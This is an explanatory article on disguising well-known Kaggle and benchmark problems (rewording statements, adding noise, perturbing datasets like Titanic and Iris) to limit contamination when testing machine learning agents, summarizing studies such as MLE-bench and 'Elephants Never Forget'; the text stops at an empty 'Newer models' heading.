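# Disguising known machine learning problems to hide their public solutions

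## What it means to disguise a machine learning problem

Disguising a machine learning problem means changing a known problem so that a solver does not recognize it, while keeping the task the same. In a machine learning problem, the solver must build a program that learns from example data to make predictions. The solvers are mostly agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter, so they can open a dataset, write a program, run it, read the score and try again. AI developers and outside researchers want to measure how well agents do this work, partly because agents that did it well could speed up AI development. Public problems are the most convenient tests, but their solutions are often public too, and a language model may have seen them in training. To try to remove that advantage, testers may reword the problem statement, rename the dataset's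 columns or slightly change its numbers.

### Why testers reuse public problems

Many of the problems come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. An organizer posts a dataset and a scoring rule, competitors submit predictions for cases whose true answers they cannot see, and a leaderboard ranks the results. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used 75 of these competitions to build *MLE-bench*, a test of agents. They started with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those from Kaggle's less closely vetted community section, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The 75 they chose include predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade and finding ink in ancient scrolls. Organizers had offered nearly $2 million in prizes across the 75 competitions, and few testers could afford to commission similar problems from scratch.

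Kaggle also records how well people did, which helps outsiders interpret a program's score. According to *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026), a program with an error of 0.405 on Kaggle's bike-rental forecasting problem would have placed 265th, ahead of about 92% of the teams. This comparison matters enough that *DSGym* (2026), a framework for testing and training data science agents, accepts a Kaggle competition only if it has a leaderboard.

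Much else stays online after a competition closes. Competitors publish their programs as notebooks, web pages that mix code with its output and commentary, and winners often explain their approach in the discussion forum. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a study of creativity in agents, reconstructed people's attempts from two datasets that Kaggle maintains. For seven of the study's ten competitions, the public record included several participants who had each submitted at least eight scored notebooks over most of the contest. Anyone collecting code to train a language model can collect the same files.

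Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. For example, the web pages that a developer collected might include a forum post about a winning entry. Chan and colleagues borrow a different definition, in which the word refers to the effect, an artificially high benchmark score that does not carry over to new problems. The distinction is useful because training on a solution may not raise a model's score.

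Exposure can also be deliberate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a crawler that looks for open Kaggle competitions and a pipeline that converts their data into tasks in the style of MLE-bench. A solver agent then works through the tasks, apparently so that the records of its work can be used for training.

Researchers who report Kaggle-based scores now acknowledge the problem in their papers. Tan and colleagues ran a system of agents on 16 competitions and found that it beat, on average, 71% of the human leaderboard. In an appendix, they write that the underlying models may already have been exposed to the task descriptions, the feature-engineering recipes or even full solution code. They ask readers not to take the scores as "a measurement of solving each task from scratch". Their comparison between two systems built on the same language model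 is more reliable because both systems start with the same exposure, although they note that one might exploit it better than the other and that they did not measure this. Testers turned to Kaggle for the comparison with people, which has no such control for prior exposure.

A second 2026 paper, *AIRA_2*, raises a related doubt about agents that improve with more computing time. Longer search may produce new ideas, or it may only raise the chance that the model recalls a public solution. The paper also presents an argument for accepting such recall, which is that researchers routinely build on each other's work, so an agent might as well start from winning solutions and try to improve on them. That seems right for an agent in practical use, but it doesn't help a tester predict how the agent will do on a problem that nobody has solved yet.

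An alternative to disguise is to use only new problems. *TML-Bench* (2026) takes competitions that opened in late October 2025 or after, picks models whose training data ends before then, and turns off internet access during the test. This is a cleaner control than any disguise, but it soon stops working, because the training data of a model from the following year may include all of these competitions. It also excludes the many older competitions, which disguise is meant to keep usable.

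### One problem in four parts

In Kaggle's best-known beginner competition, open since 2012, entrants predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. The competition has a problem statement, data, code, and names that link these together. A tester can disguise each of the four.

The problem statement, which sets the task, recounts the Titanic disaster, describes two tables and gives the scoring rule, according to the copy of Kaggle's text on HeroX, a website for prize competitions. One table covers 891 passengers and shows who survived. The other covers 418 passengers and omits whether they survived. The solver must submit a file with a 0 or a 1 for each of the 418, and the score is the percentage that are correct.

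The data are the rows themselves. The first row describes Mr. Owen Harris Braund, a 22-year-old man in third class who had one sibling or spouse aboard and did not survive. A software package on the website of the R Project, which maintains a programming language for statistics, prints this row.

The code around a machine learning problem includes the program that grades submissions, notebooks that help beginners start, and whatever the solver writes. In Illinois Tech's *CS 100 Lab 8*, students copy a public Titanic notebook and submit a version that scores at least 78%.

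The names are easy to overlook because they appear inside the other parts of the problem. The table has columns named "Pclass", for passenger class, and "Embarked", for the port where the passenger boarded. The statement has to explain these names, and the code has to use them. A tester who turns the shipwreck into a factory fire but leaves "Embarked" in the table has barely disguised the problem. If the tester renames the column in the table, the starter code has to change too, or the task will break.

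*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) divides a problem by what an engineer needs to run it: a description, datasets, a metric, a computing environment and a submission format. For disguise, the metric and submission format belong with the problem statement. The human leaderboard needs no disguise because the tester can hide it from the solver.

Two further terms apply to all four parts. The surface form of a problem is its wording, names, units, order and formatting, such as whether the table gives fares in pounds or pence. Its structure is the relations among its parts that determine which solutions work and how well. Part of the Titanic problem's structure is that women survived more often than men, so a program that predicts survival from sex alone does better than chance.

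Two problems are isomorphic when they look different but their parts and solutions correspond one to one. Suppose a tester disguises the Titanic dataset by presenting the passengers as workers in a burning factory, passenger class as the floor they worked on, and survival as escape, without changing how the columns relate to each other. The new problem is isomorphic to the old one, so any program that predicts survival well will predict escape equally well once someone translates the names.

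### What a model may bring from training

A model can get a public solution as answers, code or a method, and a disguise that blocks one may not block another.

The stored answers are the labels, the true outcomes the solver should predict. The Titanic is an extreme case because the answers are in the historical record. A public table called *titanic3* lists 1,309 passengers by name and shows whether each survived. R Project's *Titanic*, which joins Kaggle's two tables, also has 1,309 rows, with survival left blank for the test passengers. Anyone with *titanic3* and Kaggle's tables could presumably fill in most of the blanks by matching names. Kaggle asks competitors not to look up the answers, but many evidently do. RPubs' *Titanic Competition in Kaggle* (2023), a personal post, says that many entries score 100% and that people usually attribute this to the full public data.

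A language model could do the same from memory. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce specific training material, either word for word or in a form that works the same way. Chan and colleagues report in a footnote that the base model of GPT-4, given the first few rows of the Titanic data, could continue with several more.

Stored code is a program that the model can reproduce, perhaps with cosmetic changes. A notebook that thousands of beginners have copied is likely to be stored this way.

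The recipe is the reusable method in a public solution, as distinct from its exact code or answers. It includes which features to compute, what type of model to train, and which tricks help. A Louisiana State University project report gives a typical recipe for the Titanic problem. It extracts the title ("Mr.", "Mrs.") from each passenger's name, uses surnames to identify families, and fills in missing ages and fares. Someone who has read the report can apply the recipe in a new program that shares no code with the original.

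The safeguards in MLE-bench show how stored answers, stored code and the recipe differ. MLE-bench guards against stored answers by forbidding an agent to write its predictions by hand; they must come from a model that the agent has trained. This rule is needed because Kaggle often keeps its original test answers private, and in those cases MLE-bench uses new test sets made from the public training data, so the answers are already online. To catch stored code, MLE-bench compares each submission with the competition's top 50 public notebooks, using a tool that ignores variable names, and disqualifies any submission that is more than 60% similar to one of them. It has no comparable check for the recipe, and Chan and colleagues say that the reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect.

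Disguise is attractive partly because it might reach where these checks do not. Its direct effects, though, fall on answers and code:

| Part changed | Titanic example | Stored answers | Stored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The text no longer mentions a ship | Loses a cue, but a remembered table still fits the data | Loses a cue, but the code still runs |
| Data | Invented passenger names, shuffled rows, altered ages and fares | Useless once rows no longer match the public table | Still runs, unless it relies on exact values |
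| Names | "Pclass" becomes "v3" | Lose a cue, but the values still match | Fails until the solver puts in the new names |
| Code | The tester restructures the starter notebook | Unaffected | Harder to continue word for word |

The recipe is not in the table because none of these changes directly stops it from working. Grouping families by surname still works with invented surnames, as long as relatives share one. Changing any of the four parts can prevent a solver from using the recipe only if the solver doesn't recognize the original problem and so never comes up with the recipe. A tester could also delete the titles from the passengers' names, which would disable part of the LSU recipe, but this would create a different problem from the one that Kaggle's competitors solved.

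### What a disguise has to achieve

A disguise must meet three demands. The first is that the task stay the same, so that a correct solution to the original remains correct after translation. Converting the fares in the Titanic dataset to pence preserves the task, but asking the solver to predict the fare instead of survival changes it, however well the new version hides the ship.

Scores on the disguised problem must also stay comparable with those on the original, or the tester can't use the human leaderboard to rank an agent. In another of the competitions that Tan and colleagues used, raising a solution's score by 0.00036, from 0.87862 to 0.87898, moved it from 123rd place to 18th because so many teams had nearly the same score. A disguise that made the problem harder or easier by a similar margin would shift an agent's rank by as much, with no change in the agent's skill. Testers face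 a milder version of this problem even without a disguise. When Chan and colleagues made new test sets, they checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on the new set as on the old.

Finally, the solver must not recognize the problem, meaning it must not identify the original behind the disguise, whether or not it says so. An agent that remarks "this looks like the Titanic data" has recognized the problem, and so has one that silently makes the same identification and starts extracting titles from a column of invented names. Silent recognition is hard to detect because an agent that had never seen the problem might get the same idea from the data and write much the same program. Testers cannot distinguish the two cases by task score either. When Chan and colleagues reworded the statements of all 75 competitions, GPT-4o scored about as well as before, but that result alone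 does not show whether it still recognized the problems or had never relied on recognizing them. Preventing recognition may also conflict with the requirement that scores stay comparable.

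## Rewriting the task statement

The statement is the easiest part of a problem to disguise, because a tester can edit it without touching the data or the code. Edits range from deleting a name to garbling the text until people can't read it. Stronger edits hide more of the original but are also more likely to change the task.

### Ways to change the text

The mildest edit is to remove the name of the source. For a Kaggle competition, this means deleting the title, the organizer, the links and the word "Kaggle". A tester may also have to edit the scaffold, which is the program that prompts the model, runs its code and passes back the results. The AIDE scaffold, for example, was designed for Kaggle competitions, so Chan and colleagues added an option that hides its references to Kaggle.

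The next step is to cut text the solver does not need. The table paraphrases one MLE-bench task statement before and after Chan and colleagues rewrote it. The task comes from a 2019 competition on the properties of molecules.

| Part of the statement | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Invites readers to try their skills on molecules and explains a laboratory technique related to MRI | Cut |
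| Task | Predict the magnetic interaction between two atoms, called the scalar coupling constant; explains why chemists want a fast method | Predict the scalar coupling constant for pairs of atoms from the atom types, the coupling type and the molecule's structure |
| Organizer | Names a research group and four British universities, with prizes, deadlines and a citation | Cut |
| Scoring | Gives a formula, defines its symbols and states the best possible score | One sentence: the log of the mean absolute error for each coupling type, averaged across types |
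| Files | Describes each file and its columns | Describes the same files in almost the same words |

The new statement keeps every file and column name, so it is less anonymous than it looks. A model trained on notebooks from the competition has probably seen "scalar_coupling_constant" and "mulliken_charges.csv" together many times. The row numbers in the sample submission are unchanged too. The cuts also removed a useful warning that several files cover only the training molecules. An agent can still find this out by opening the files, but it may waste time on a plan that needs them for the test molecules.

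Paraphrasing goes further by replacing the sentences that remain, and language models can do it in bulk. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write five paraphrases of each task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They told the model to vary the sentence structure, vocabulary, order of information and level of formality, without adding or dropping any requirement or changing function names. Keeping the names is sensible because a program that checks a solution usually calls the function by its name, but it means that a distinctive name survives the paraphrase.

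Translation changes every word of the prose. *ML²B* (Trofimova, Shamina et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to translate the statements of 35 Kaggle competitions from English into 13 other languages, from French to Kazakh, and had bilingual researchers correct the results. It then tested agents on 15 of the competitions, using a quality score that runs from 0 to 1 and mainly rewards matching or beating a baseline solution. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.756 in English and 0.768 on average across all 14 languages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.689 and 0.732. Gemini's pass rate averaged 76% in translation, against 84% in English, while GPT-4.1-mini's hardly changed.

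So translation mostly preserves the task, at least for these models. The scores are weak evidence of whether it hides the original problem. Ten of the 15 competitions had no public solution code, so failing to recognize those problems would have made little difference to the models' scores. Trofimova and colleagues wanted to measure how well models work in other languages, and they left the data files unchanged.

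The harshest edit adds noise, such as typos, missing words or a text that stops halfway. (A tester can also replace the whole story of a problem, as when the Titanic becomes a factory fire. That changes much more than the wording, and a later section covers it.)

### OpenAI's experiment with 75 statements

Chan and colleagues rewrote their 75 statements by hand in 2024, in the style of the table above. They gave the new statements to GPT-4o, running in AIDE, and repeated the whole test 10 times. They counted how often the agent's score would have earned a medal on Kaggle. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a medal requires a place in the top 10%. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.5% of attempts on the original statements (standard error 0.6 percentage points) and 8.4% on the rewritten ones (standard error 1.0 percentage points).

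These scores are almost equal, but the uncertainty is large relative to them. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 2.4. The experiment therefore cannot exclude a loss of 2 points, which would be nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's score, but it does make it unlikely that half of GPT-4o's medals depended on details that the rewriting removed. To halve the standard error on the rewritten statements, Chan and colleagues would have needed about 40 repetitions, each of which, by their figures, takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor.

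GPT-4o also had few medals to lose. In the main experiment, which used the original statements, it won none in 11 of the 19 categories of competition that Chan and colleagues list, including object detection and image segmentation, so no disguise could have lowered its score there. But winners' write-ups exist for many of these competitions, and a model that could recall and apply them should have done better. GPT-4o's poor results on the undisguised competitions are therefore some evidence that it was getting little from public solutions.

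The disguise was weak because Chan and colleagues left the data files unchanged, as the molecule example shows. They also did not report checking whether GPT-4o could still identify the competitions.

A second test approached the question from the other side, by asking whether GPT-4o did better on the competitions that it knew best. Chan and colleagues measured familiarity with the base model of GPT-4o, the version that exists before a developer trains it to follow instructions. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. These probabilities tend to be higher for documents that the model saw in training. For a document of n tokens, the familiarity score is the average

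F = (1/n) × [p(t₁) + p(t₂ | t₁) + … + p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)].

For each competition, they averaged this score over the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, most of which are winners' accounts of their methods. They found no correlation between this average and GPT-4o's performance, measured on a scale from the sample submission's score to the gold medal threshold.

This test has the advantage that it covers the recipe, but average token probability is a rough measure of exposure. A page of stock phrases scores high even if the model has never seen it, and a page full of unusual chemical terms may score low even if it appeared many times in training. If the training data contained all 75 competitions, as it may well have, differences in score would mostly reflect how predictable the writing is. The competitions also differ in difficulty, which could hide a modest benefit from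 familiarity.

Chan and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect on their results, though they allow for subtler effects and make no guarantees about later models. Models may already have differed in 2024. When the team tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, the service kept blocking its output as "recitation", meaning text too close to existing material. This is only a hint, because commonplace code might have triggered the filter.

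Later systems score far higher. On the official leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain, two systems built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro Preview had won medals in 61.3% of attempts by February 2026. Another system, which combines four models, had reached 77.8%, but its makers acknowledge that it uses leaked test labels. The leaderboard doesn't list scores for rewritten task statements, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 result holds for these systems.

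A repeat would be more informative now. One of the two systems at 61.3% has a standard error of 1.3 points from its reported runs, so a comparison between original and rewritten statements would have a standard error of about 1.9. Losing a quarter of the score would mean a drop of about 15 points, far larger than that error. But the tester would first have to repair the benchmark. Chan and colleagues list four competitions in which the files reveal test answers or come close to it. In one, about requests for free pizza, a single field shows whether each request succeeded, and rewriting the statement would not remove that field.

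### When the rewrite is harder to follow

A rewritten statement can also change the score by being clearer or less clear than the original. In MLE-bench's experiment, cutting the background might have helped GPT-4o focus on the task while losing cues hurt it, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

Trofimova and colleagues provide some evidence that the format matters. For 10 competitions, they compared MLE-bench's rewritten statements with their own, which are short, follow a fixed structure and include a human-checked summary of the data. An agent based on DeepSeek-Reasoner, again in AIDE, made three attempts at each competition, with three hours for each attempt. All 30 attempts with the structured statements produced a working solution, compared with 25 of 30 with MLE-bench's rewritten statements. The five failures were in different competitions. If the two formats were equally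 reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20.

The structured statements also led to better scores in five of the 10 competitions, the number expected by chance. Some of that advantage may again reflect failed runs, since Trofimova and colleagues gave each one the worst possible score, 0 or 100 depending on the metric, and one failure in three attempts is enough to make an average much worse.

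They read the result as confirmation that clear statements help a model understand the task without enabling shortcuts from memory. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. A clear statement could make a competition both easier to understand and easier to recognize, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. It also left out the original Kaggle statements, so it can't show how MLE-bench's rewriting affected the score. A drop in score after rewriting may come from a confusing rewrite. A tester can check for this by rewriting, in the same style, some problems that the model cannot have seen, and seeing whether its scores on those fall too.

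### Noise and "eager pattern matching"

Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) make that comparison between old and new problems in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*. They took programming exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Twenty were from around 2015, which researchers have used to test models for years. Another 20 were published in March 2025, after the release of the five models in the study, which included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3. They damaged the text of the exercises in three ways, by adding typos, deleting words or cutting off the end, each at ten levels of severity up to 1.0.

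As one would expect, noise sharply lowered the models' scores on the new exercises. They lost 49% of their original score at a noise level of 0.3 and failed all 900 attempts above 0.7. On the old exercises, they lost only 5% at 0.3 and still succeeded in 122 of 900 attempts above 0.7.

People could not have done this. Sendyka and colleagues showed samples to four researchers with strong coding and mathematical skills and asked how many they thought they could understand. None of the four thought any programming exercise was solvable above a level of 0.5. They did not try to solve the exercises, but some of the examples leave little doubt that people would fail. One exercise was cut to "Given a signed 32-bit integ". All five models responded with a program that reverses the digits of an integer, which correctly solves the original exercise, although the fragment doesn't mention reversing.

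Sendyka and colleagues call this eager pattern matching. The model matches the text to a known problem it resembles and answers that problem, whether or not the text poses the same one. In another example, the typos left little readable beyond a limit on running time and the permitted sizes of two lists, and several models still identified the exercise as finding the median of two sorted lists. The scoring rule and file list in a Kaggle statement are similar details, and a tester is likely to keep them because the solver needs them.

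Another possible explanation is that the models are good at repairing damaged text and the old exercises are easier to repair. The old exercises were also easier to solve. Before any noise was added, each model scored between 50% and 66% on them, compared with 19% to 45% on the new ones. To test this explanation, Sendyka and colleagues wrote a new exercise in the vocabulary of the median problem, asking which of two sorted lists, joined end to end, was longer. All five models could solve it when the text was clean. After the team added noise, three answered the median problem instead and the other two wrote unrelated code. The team reports similar results with other exercises.

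They also tried a look-alike with no noise, which asked for the separate medians of two lists and did not say that the lists were sorted. All five models returned the familiar program for the single median of two sorted lists. If someone disguising a problem accidentally changes the task, a model may likewise recognize the original and answer that instead, and the tester may mistake this for a lack of skill.

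Adding noise to the task statement is a poor way to disguise a known problem. At a noise level of 0.3, a model loses about half of its performance on an unfamiliar exercise but almost none on a famous one. Adding noise to a contaminated benchmark may therefore increase the advantage of a model that remembers the answers over one that has to read the question.

The same property makes noise useful for detecting contamination, and Sendyka and colleagues propose measuring how fast the score falls as noise increases. Results on their third dataset show that this test is not yet reliable. They applied the noise to 20 problems from MATH, a public collection of mathematics problems from 2021. The models lost half of their score at a noise level of only 0.19, compared with 0.29 on the new LeetCode exercises and 0.70 on the old ones. Yet they solved some of the MATH problems even at the highest noise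 level. Sendyka and colleagues suspect that the score fell early because the MATH problems are four to six times shorter and so contain less repetition. If they are right, a Kaggle statement, which often runs to several pages, would remain recognizable even with a lot of noise.

### Knowing a problem in other words

Memory of the exact text does not explain the noise results well, since little of that text was left. Spiesberger and colleagues studied what models learn from reworded copies of a problem by deliberately adding such copies to the training data. They call this soft contamination. Developers usually remove test problems from their training data by searching for matching strings of words, which misses reworded copies.

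They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. For each of three benchmarks, they trained the model on either exact or reworded copies of half the problems, together with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on the original wording of both halves. The benchmarks were MBPP, the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and the murder mysteries in MuSR, in which the solver must pick the killer from two suspects. They reworded the mysteries by generating new narratives from the same chains of clues. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved.

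| Benchmark | Before this training | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded copies: trained half | Reworded copies: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR mysteries | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic (paraphrase only) | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

On the mysteries, reworded copies helped almost as much as exact ones. Two further versions, which also changed some clues that did not affect the answer, gave the same result. But the gain was just as large on mysteries the model had not trained on, so the model seems to have learned how to handle this type of problem in general. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because it did not extend to a similar collection of mysteries from another source.

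The pattern reversed on ZebraLogic, where training on exact copies raised the score on the trained half by 11.5 points and training on paraphrases raised it by only 2.3. Training on paraphrases that also had swapped puzzle categories (colors for shapes, for example) and shuffled clues lowered the score to 28.0%. MBPP's results fell in between, but they are less reliable because the scores on its two halves differed by 6 points before this training.

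An experiment with less contamination bears more directly on disguise. Spiesberger and colleagues took 125 of the mysteries, made four reworded copies of each, and mixed these 500 copies into a training set of 10,000 examples. The model then solved 66.4% of the 125 mysteries in their original wording and 54.4% of the other 125. An identical model trained only on clean data solved 50.0% of the full set. The contaminated model thus did 12 points better on the problems it had trained on, though only in reworded form. With so few problems, this gap is about twice its standard error, but a second model, Qwen3-8B, had a gap of 13.6 points. The Qwen3 results were noisy in other respects, and the model trained only on clean data also improved by more than expected.

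Disguising a task involves the opposite transfer, from an original in the training data to a reworded version in the test. Spiesberger and colleagues did not test this, but if a model can apply what it learned from a new wording to the old one, it can probably do the reverse.

Real training data also blur the distinction, because they often contain the same problem in several wordings. The team searched all of the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and 1% of the data from its earlier ones. They found at least one reworded or exact copy for 77.5% of the problems in a test drawn from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP. A language model labeled the matches, and many MBPP tasks are so simple that other people would have written them independently. Kaggle competitions are more distinctive, but hundreds of competitors may have described the same one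 in their own words in notebooks and forum posts. A model trained on those pages would already have seen many paraphrases of the problem before a tester wrote another.

The difference between the benchmarks suggests that rewording might work when a model has memorized a specific answer. A logic puzzle has one such answer, and a model that has stored it with the exact text may fail to retrieve it from a paraphrase. The model learned something closer to a method from the mysteries, and that method kept working under every rewording the team tried. A Kaggle recipe is also a method, so a tester who changes only the task statement should expect the recipe to remain mostly useful.

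## Changing the names and numbers in a well-known dataset

The solver has to open the data however the task is worded, and may recognize a famous table from its column names, values or row order.

### How a language model can know a table

Most public tables circulate as CSV files, in which each row is a line of text and commas separate the values. The Iris dataset, for example, gives four measurements and the species for each of 150 flowers. The line for the first flower is "5.1,3.5,1.4,0.2,Iris-setosa". A language model learns to predict such a line like any other text, and if the file appears in enough tutorials and notebooks, the model may be able to reproduce it.

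In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) studied how often this happens and how it affects test scores. In one example, they gave GPT-4 the value of the NASDAQ index on 20 successive days and asked for the next day's value. Its average error was 0.07% for days in 2020 and 1.30% for days in 2022, after its training data ended. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022. GPT-4 had apparently memorized the 2020 values and had no skill at forecasting new ones.

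A model can also hold less exact information about a dataset. An earlier paper of the same name, by Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), separates knowledge, learning and memorization. Knowledge covers facts about the dataset, such as its column names and the values each column allows. Learning means picking up statistical relations among the columns. Memorization means reproducing particular rows more exactly than those relations would permit. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for rows from California Housing, a table of house values, it generated new ones in which the columns were correlated much as in the real data. Changing a few digits may stop a model from matching a memorized row, but it would do little to stop the model from using this less exact information.

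### Four tests of memorization

Bordt and colleagues devised four tests. In the header test, the tester gives the model the first few rows of the file and asks it to continue. The model first sees the same exercise on other datasets, so that it understands the format without learning anything about the dataset in question. In the row completion test, the tester gives the model rows from a random place in the file, and the model has to produce the next row exactly. In the feature completion test, the tester hides one highly distinctive value in a single row, such as a passenger's name, and asks the model to fill it in from the other values. The first token test repeats row completion but scores only the first token of the answer, which the tester can compare with the guesses of a conventional prediction program.

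They applied the tests to six datasets that were online before 2021. Besides Iris, Titanic and California Housing, these were Wine (chemical measurements of 178 wines), Diabetes (medical records) and Adult (census records, used to predict who earns more than $50,000). For comparison, they used four datasets that became available later and one that people must register to download, from the credit-scoring company FICO. The table shows GPT-4's results.

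| Dataset | Continued the opening rows? | Random rows completed | Distinctive values completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Yes | 125 of 136 | No suitable column |
| Wine | Yes | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 (malic acid) |
| Titanic | Yes | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 (name) |
| Diabetes | Yes | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 (family-history score) |
| Adult | Yes | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 (census weight) |
| California Housing | Yes | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 (median income) |
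| FICO | No | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 (months since oldest account) |
| Spaceship Titanic (2022) | No | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 (name) |
| Census income (2022) | No | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 (occupation) |
| Census travel (2022) | No | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 (occupation) |
| Intensive care | No | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 (glucose) |

GPT-4 had thus memorized most or all of some tables and only the opening rows of others. It probably memorized those rows so well because people print them at the top of their notebooks. For Adult and California Housing, a tester could get around this memorization just by moving the opening rows elsewhere in the file.

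Shuffling the rows would not work for Diabetes. It makes row completion impossible, because the next row is no longer the one in the training data, but it doesn't affect feature completion, which needs only one row at a time. GPT-3.5 could complete only 18 of 250 random rows in Diabetes from the rows before them, but it filled in 237 of 250 family-history scores correctly when given the rest of the patient's row.

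The first token test supports the same division. On Iris, GPT-4 got the first token right for 96% of rows, compared with 50% for the best conventional predictor. On Diabetes, the figures were 38% and 25%. On Adult, they were 27% and 26%, so GPT-4 did about as well as a model that had never seen the rows would.

Counts like these can overstate memorization, because a model can complete a predictable row without having seen it. One of the FICO rows that GPT-4 completed was among many identical rows containing only the number −9. A failed test is also weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a table, since a different prompt might have produced the rows. For these reasons, Bordt and colleagues judged each result by hand. They also ran the header and row completion tests on five open models from 2024 and mostly found that the models had memorized the opening rows but not the whole table, with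 Iris the main exception.

### The same flowers in four formats

Bordt and colleagues then presented each dataset in four formats, each more disguised than the last. The table shows the first two flowers of Iris in all four formats. The numbers are, in order, sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width.

| Format | Column names | First flower | Second flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | sepal_length, … species | 5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2, Iris-setosa | 4.9, 3.0, 1.4, 0.2, Iris-setosa |
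| Perturbed | sepal_length, … species | 5.2, 3.4, 1.3, 0.2, Iris-setosa | 5.0, 2.9, 1.3, 0.2, Iris-setosa |
| Task | Length of Sepal (cm), … Kind of Flower | 5.21, 3.43, 1.30, 0.19, Setosa | 4.99, 2.89, 1.28, 0.19, Setosa |
| Statistical | X1, X2, X3, X4, Y | 2.65, −2.76, 4.69, 4.33, 0 | 3.43, 1.30, 4.71, 4.37, 0 |

The original format copies the file, and the prompt names the dataset. For the perturbed format, Bordt and colleagues changed individual digits, aiming for an error of about 1% in each value, and replaced names and identification numbers with ones that don't occur in the original. The prompt still names the dataset, so this step mainly tests whether the model depends on exact values.

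The task format changes how the perturbed data looks. "BMI" becomes "Body Mass Index", a code of 0 becomes "False", and numbers get two decimal places and a little more noise. The prompt describes the task without naming the source. This hides little for Iris, because the new prompt still refers to "the Iris flowering plant" and few other datasets measure sepals.

The statistical format removes the meaning. The columns become X1, X2 and so on, categories become numbers, and each numeric column is standardized:

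z = c × (x − mean) / standard deviation,

where c is the same for every column. A sepal length in centimeters and an income in dollars then have the same typical size. In the printed Iris rows the signs are reversed too, so that the flower with the shortest petals has the largest X3. A program that learns from the data can adjust to all of this, but a reader can no longer tell that the rows describe flowers.

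Even small changes require some understanding of the data. A Titanic passenger's class, for example, can't change by 1%. In the Diabetes dataset, some patients have a BMI of 0, which must mean it wasn't recorded, and changing those zeros slightly would turn missing values into false ones. Bordt and colleagues left zeros alone and perturbed only columns where a slight change keeps the meaning.

The transformations reportedly did not significantly change the classification problem. This finding is precise enough for comparing accuracies in whole percentage points, but not for showing that scores on a disguised Kaggle problem remain comparable with its leaderboard.

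### What the changes cost GPT-4

To measure the effect, Bordt and colleagues showed a model 20 labeled rows and asked it to predict the label of another row, such as whether a passenger survived. The model answered without writing or running code. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent, with unweighted averages.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
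| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| *Average, well-known datasets* | *89* | *85* | *83* | *74* |
| Census income | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| Intensive care | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 |
| FICO | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
| Census travel | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 |
| *Average, other datasets* | *69* | *70* | *70* | *55* |

On the well-known datasets, GPT-4 scored an average of 6 points lower in the task format than in the original format. On the other four, it scored about 1 point higher, which is within the margin of error. Bordt and colleagues conclude that memorization had inflated the original scores. The comparison with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, supports this conclusion. GPT-4 beat it on three of the five well-known datasets in the original format but on only one in the task format, where its lead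 was within the standard error. A tester who had used only the original format might have concluded that GPT-4 was the better classifier.

Titanic accounts for half of the total loss in accuracy, and without it the average loss is 4 points. Almost all of the Titanic loss came at the first step, when accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. Logistic regression reaches only 79%, so GPT-4 was probably recalling who survived when it scored 96%. Replacing the passengers' names most likely caused the fall, because a name can be enough for GPT-4 to recall that passenger's row, but the digits changed at the same step, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

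Memorizing a dataset does not always help a model make predictions, though. GPT-3.5 could supply 238 of 250 missing Titanic names, slightly more than GPT-4, but it apparently made little use of the memorized rows, since it predicted survival with only 81% accuracy on the original data. Changing the five well-known datasets lowered its accuracy by an average of 3 points, half of GPT-4's drop. Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, which had memorized less, and these models also lost about 3 points.

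The statistical format lowered GPT-4's score by another 8 points on the well-known datasets and 15 on the others. Memorized rows can't explain the 15-point drop, because the model had not memorized those datasets. The format probably also keeps the model from using ordinary knowledge, such as what a high glucose reading suggests. A later section returns to this problem.

These results come from models that have long since been replaced, and they cover only direct prediction. An agent working on a Kaggle problem trains a program on thousands of rows, so remembered labels help it less than the recipe does. Bordt and colleagues did not test the recipe's effect.

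### Newer models

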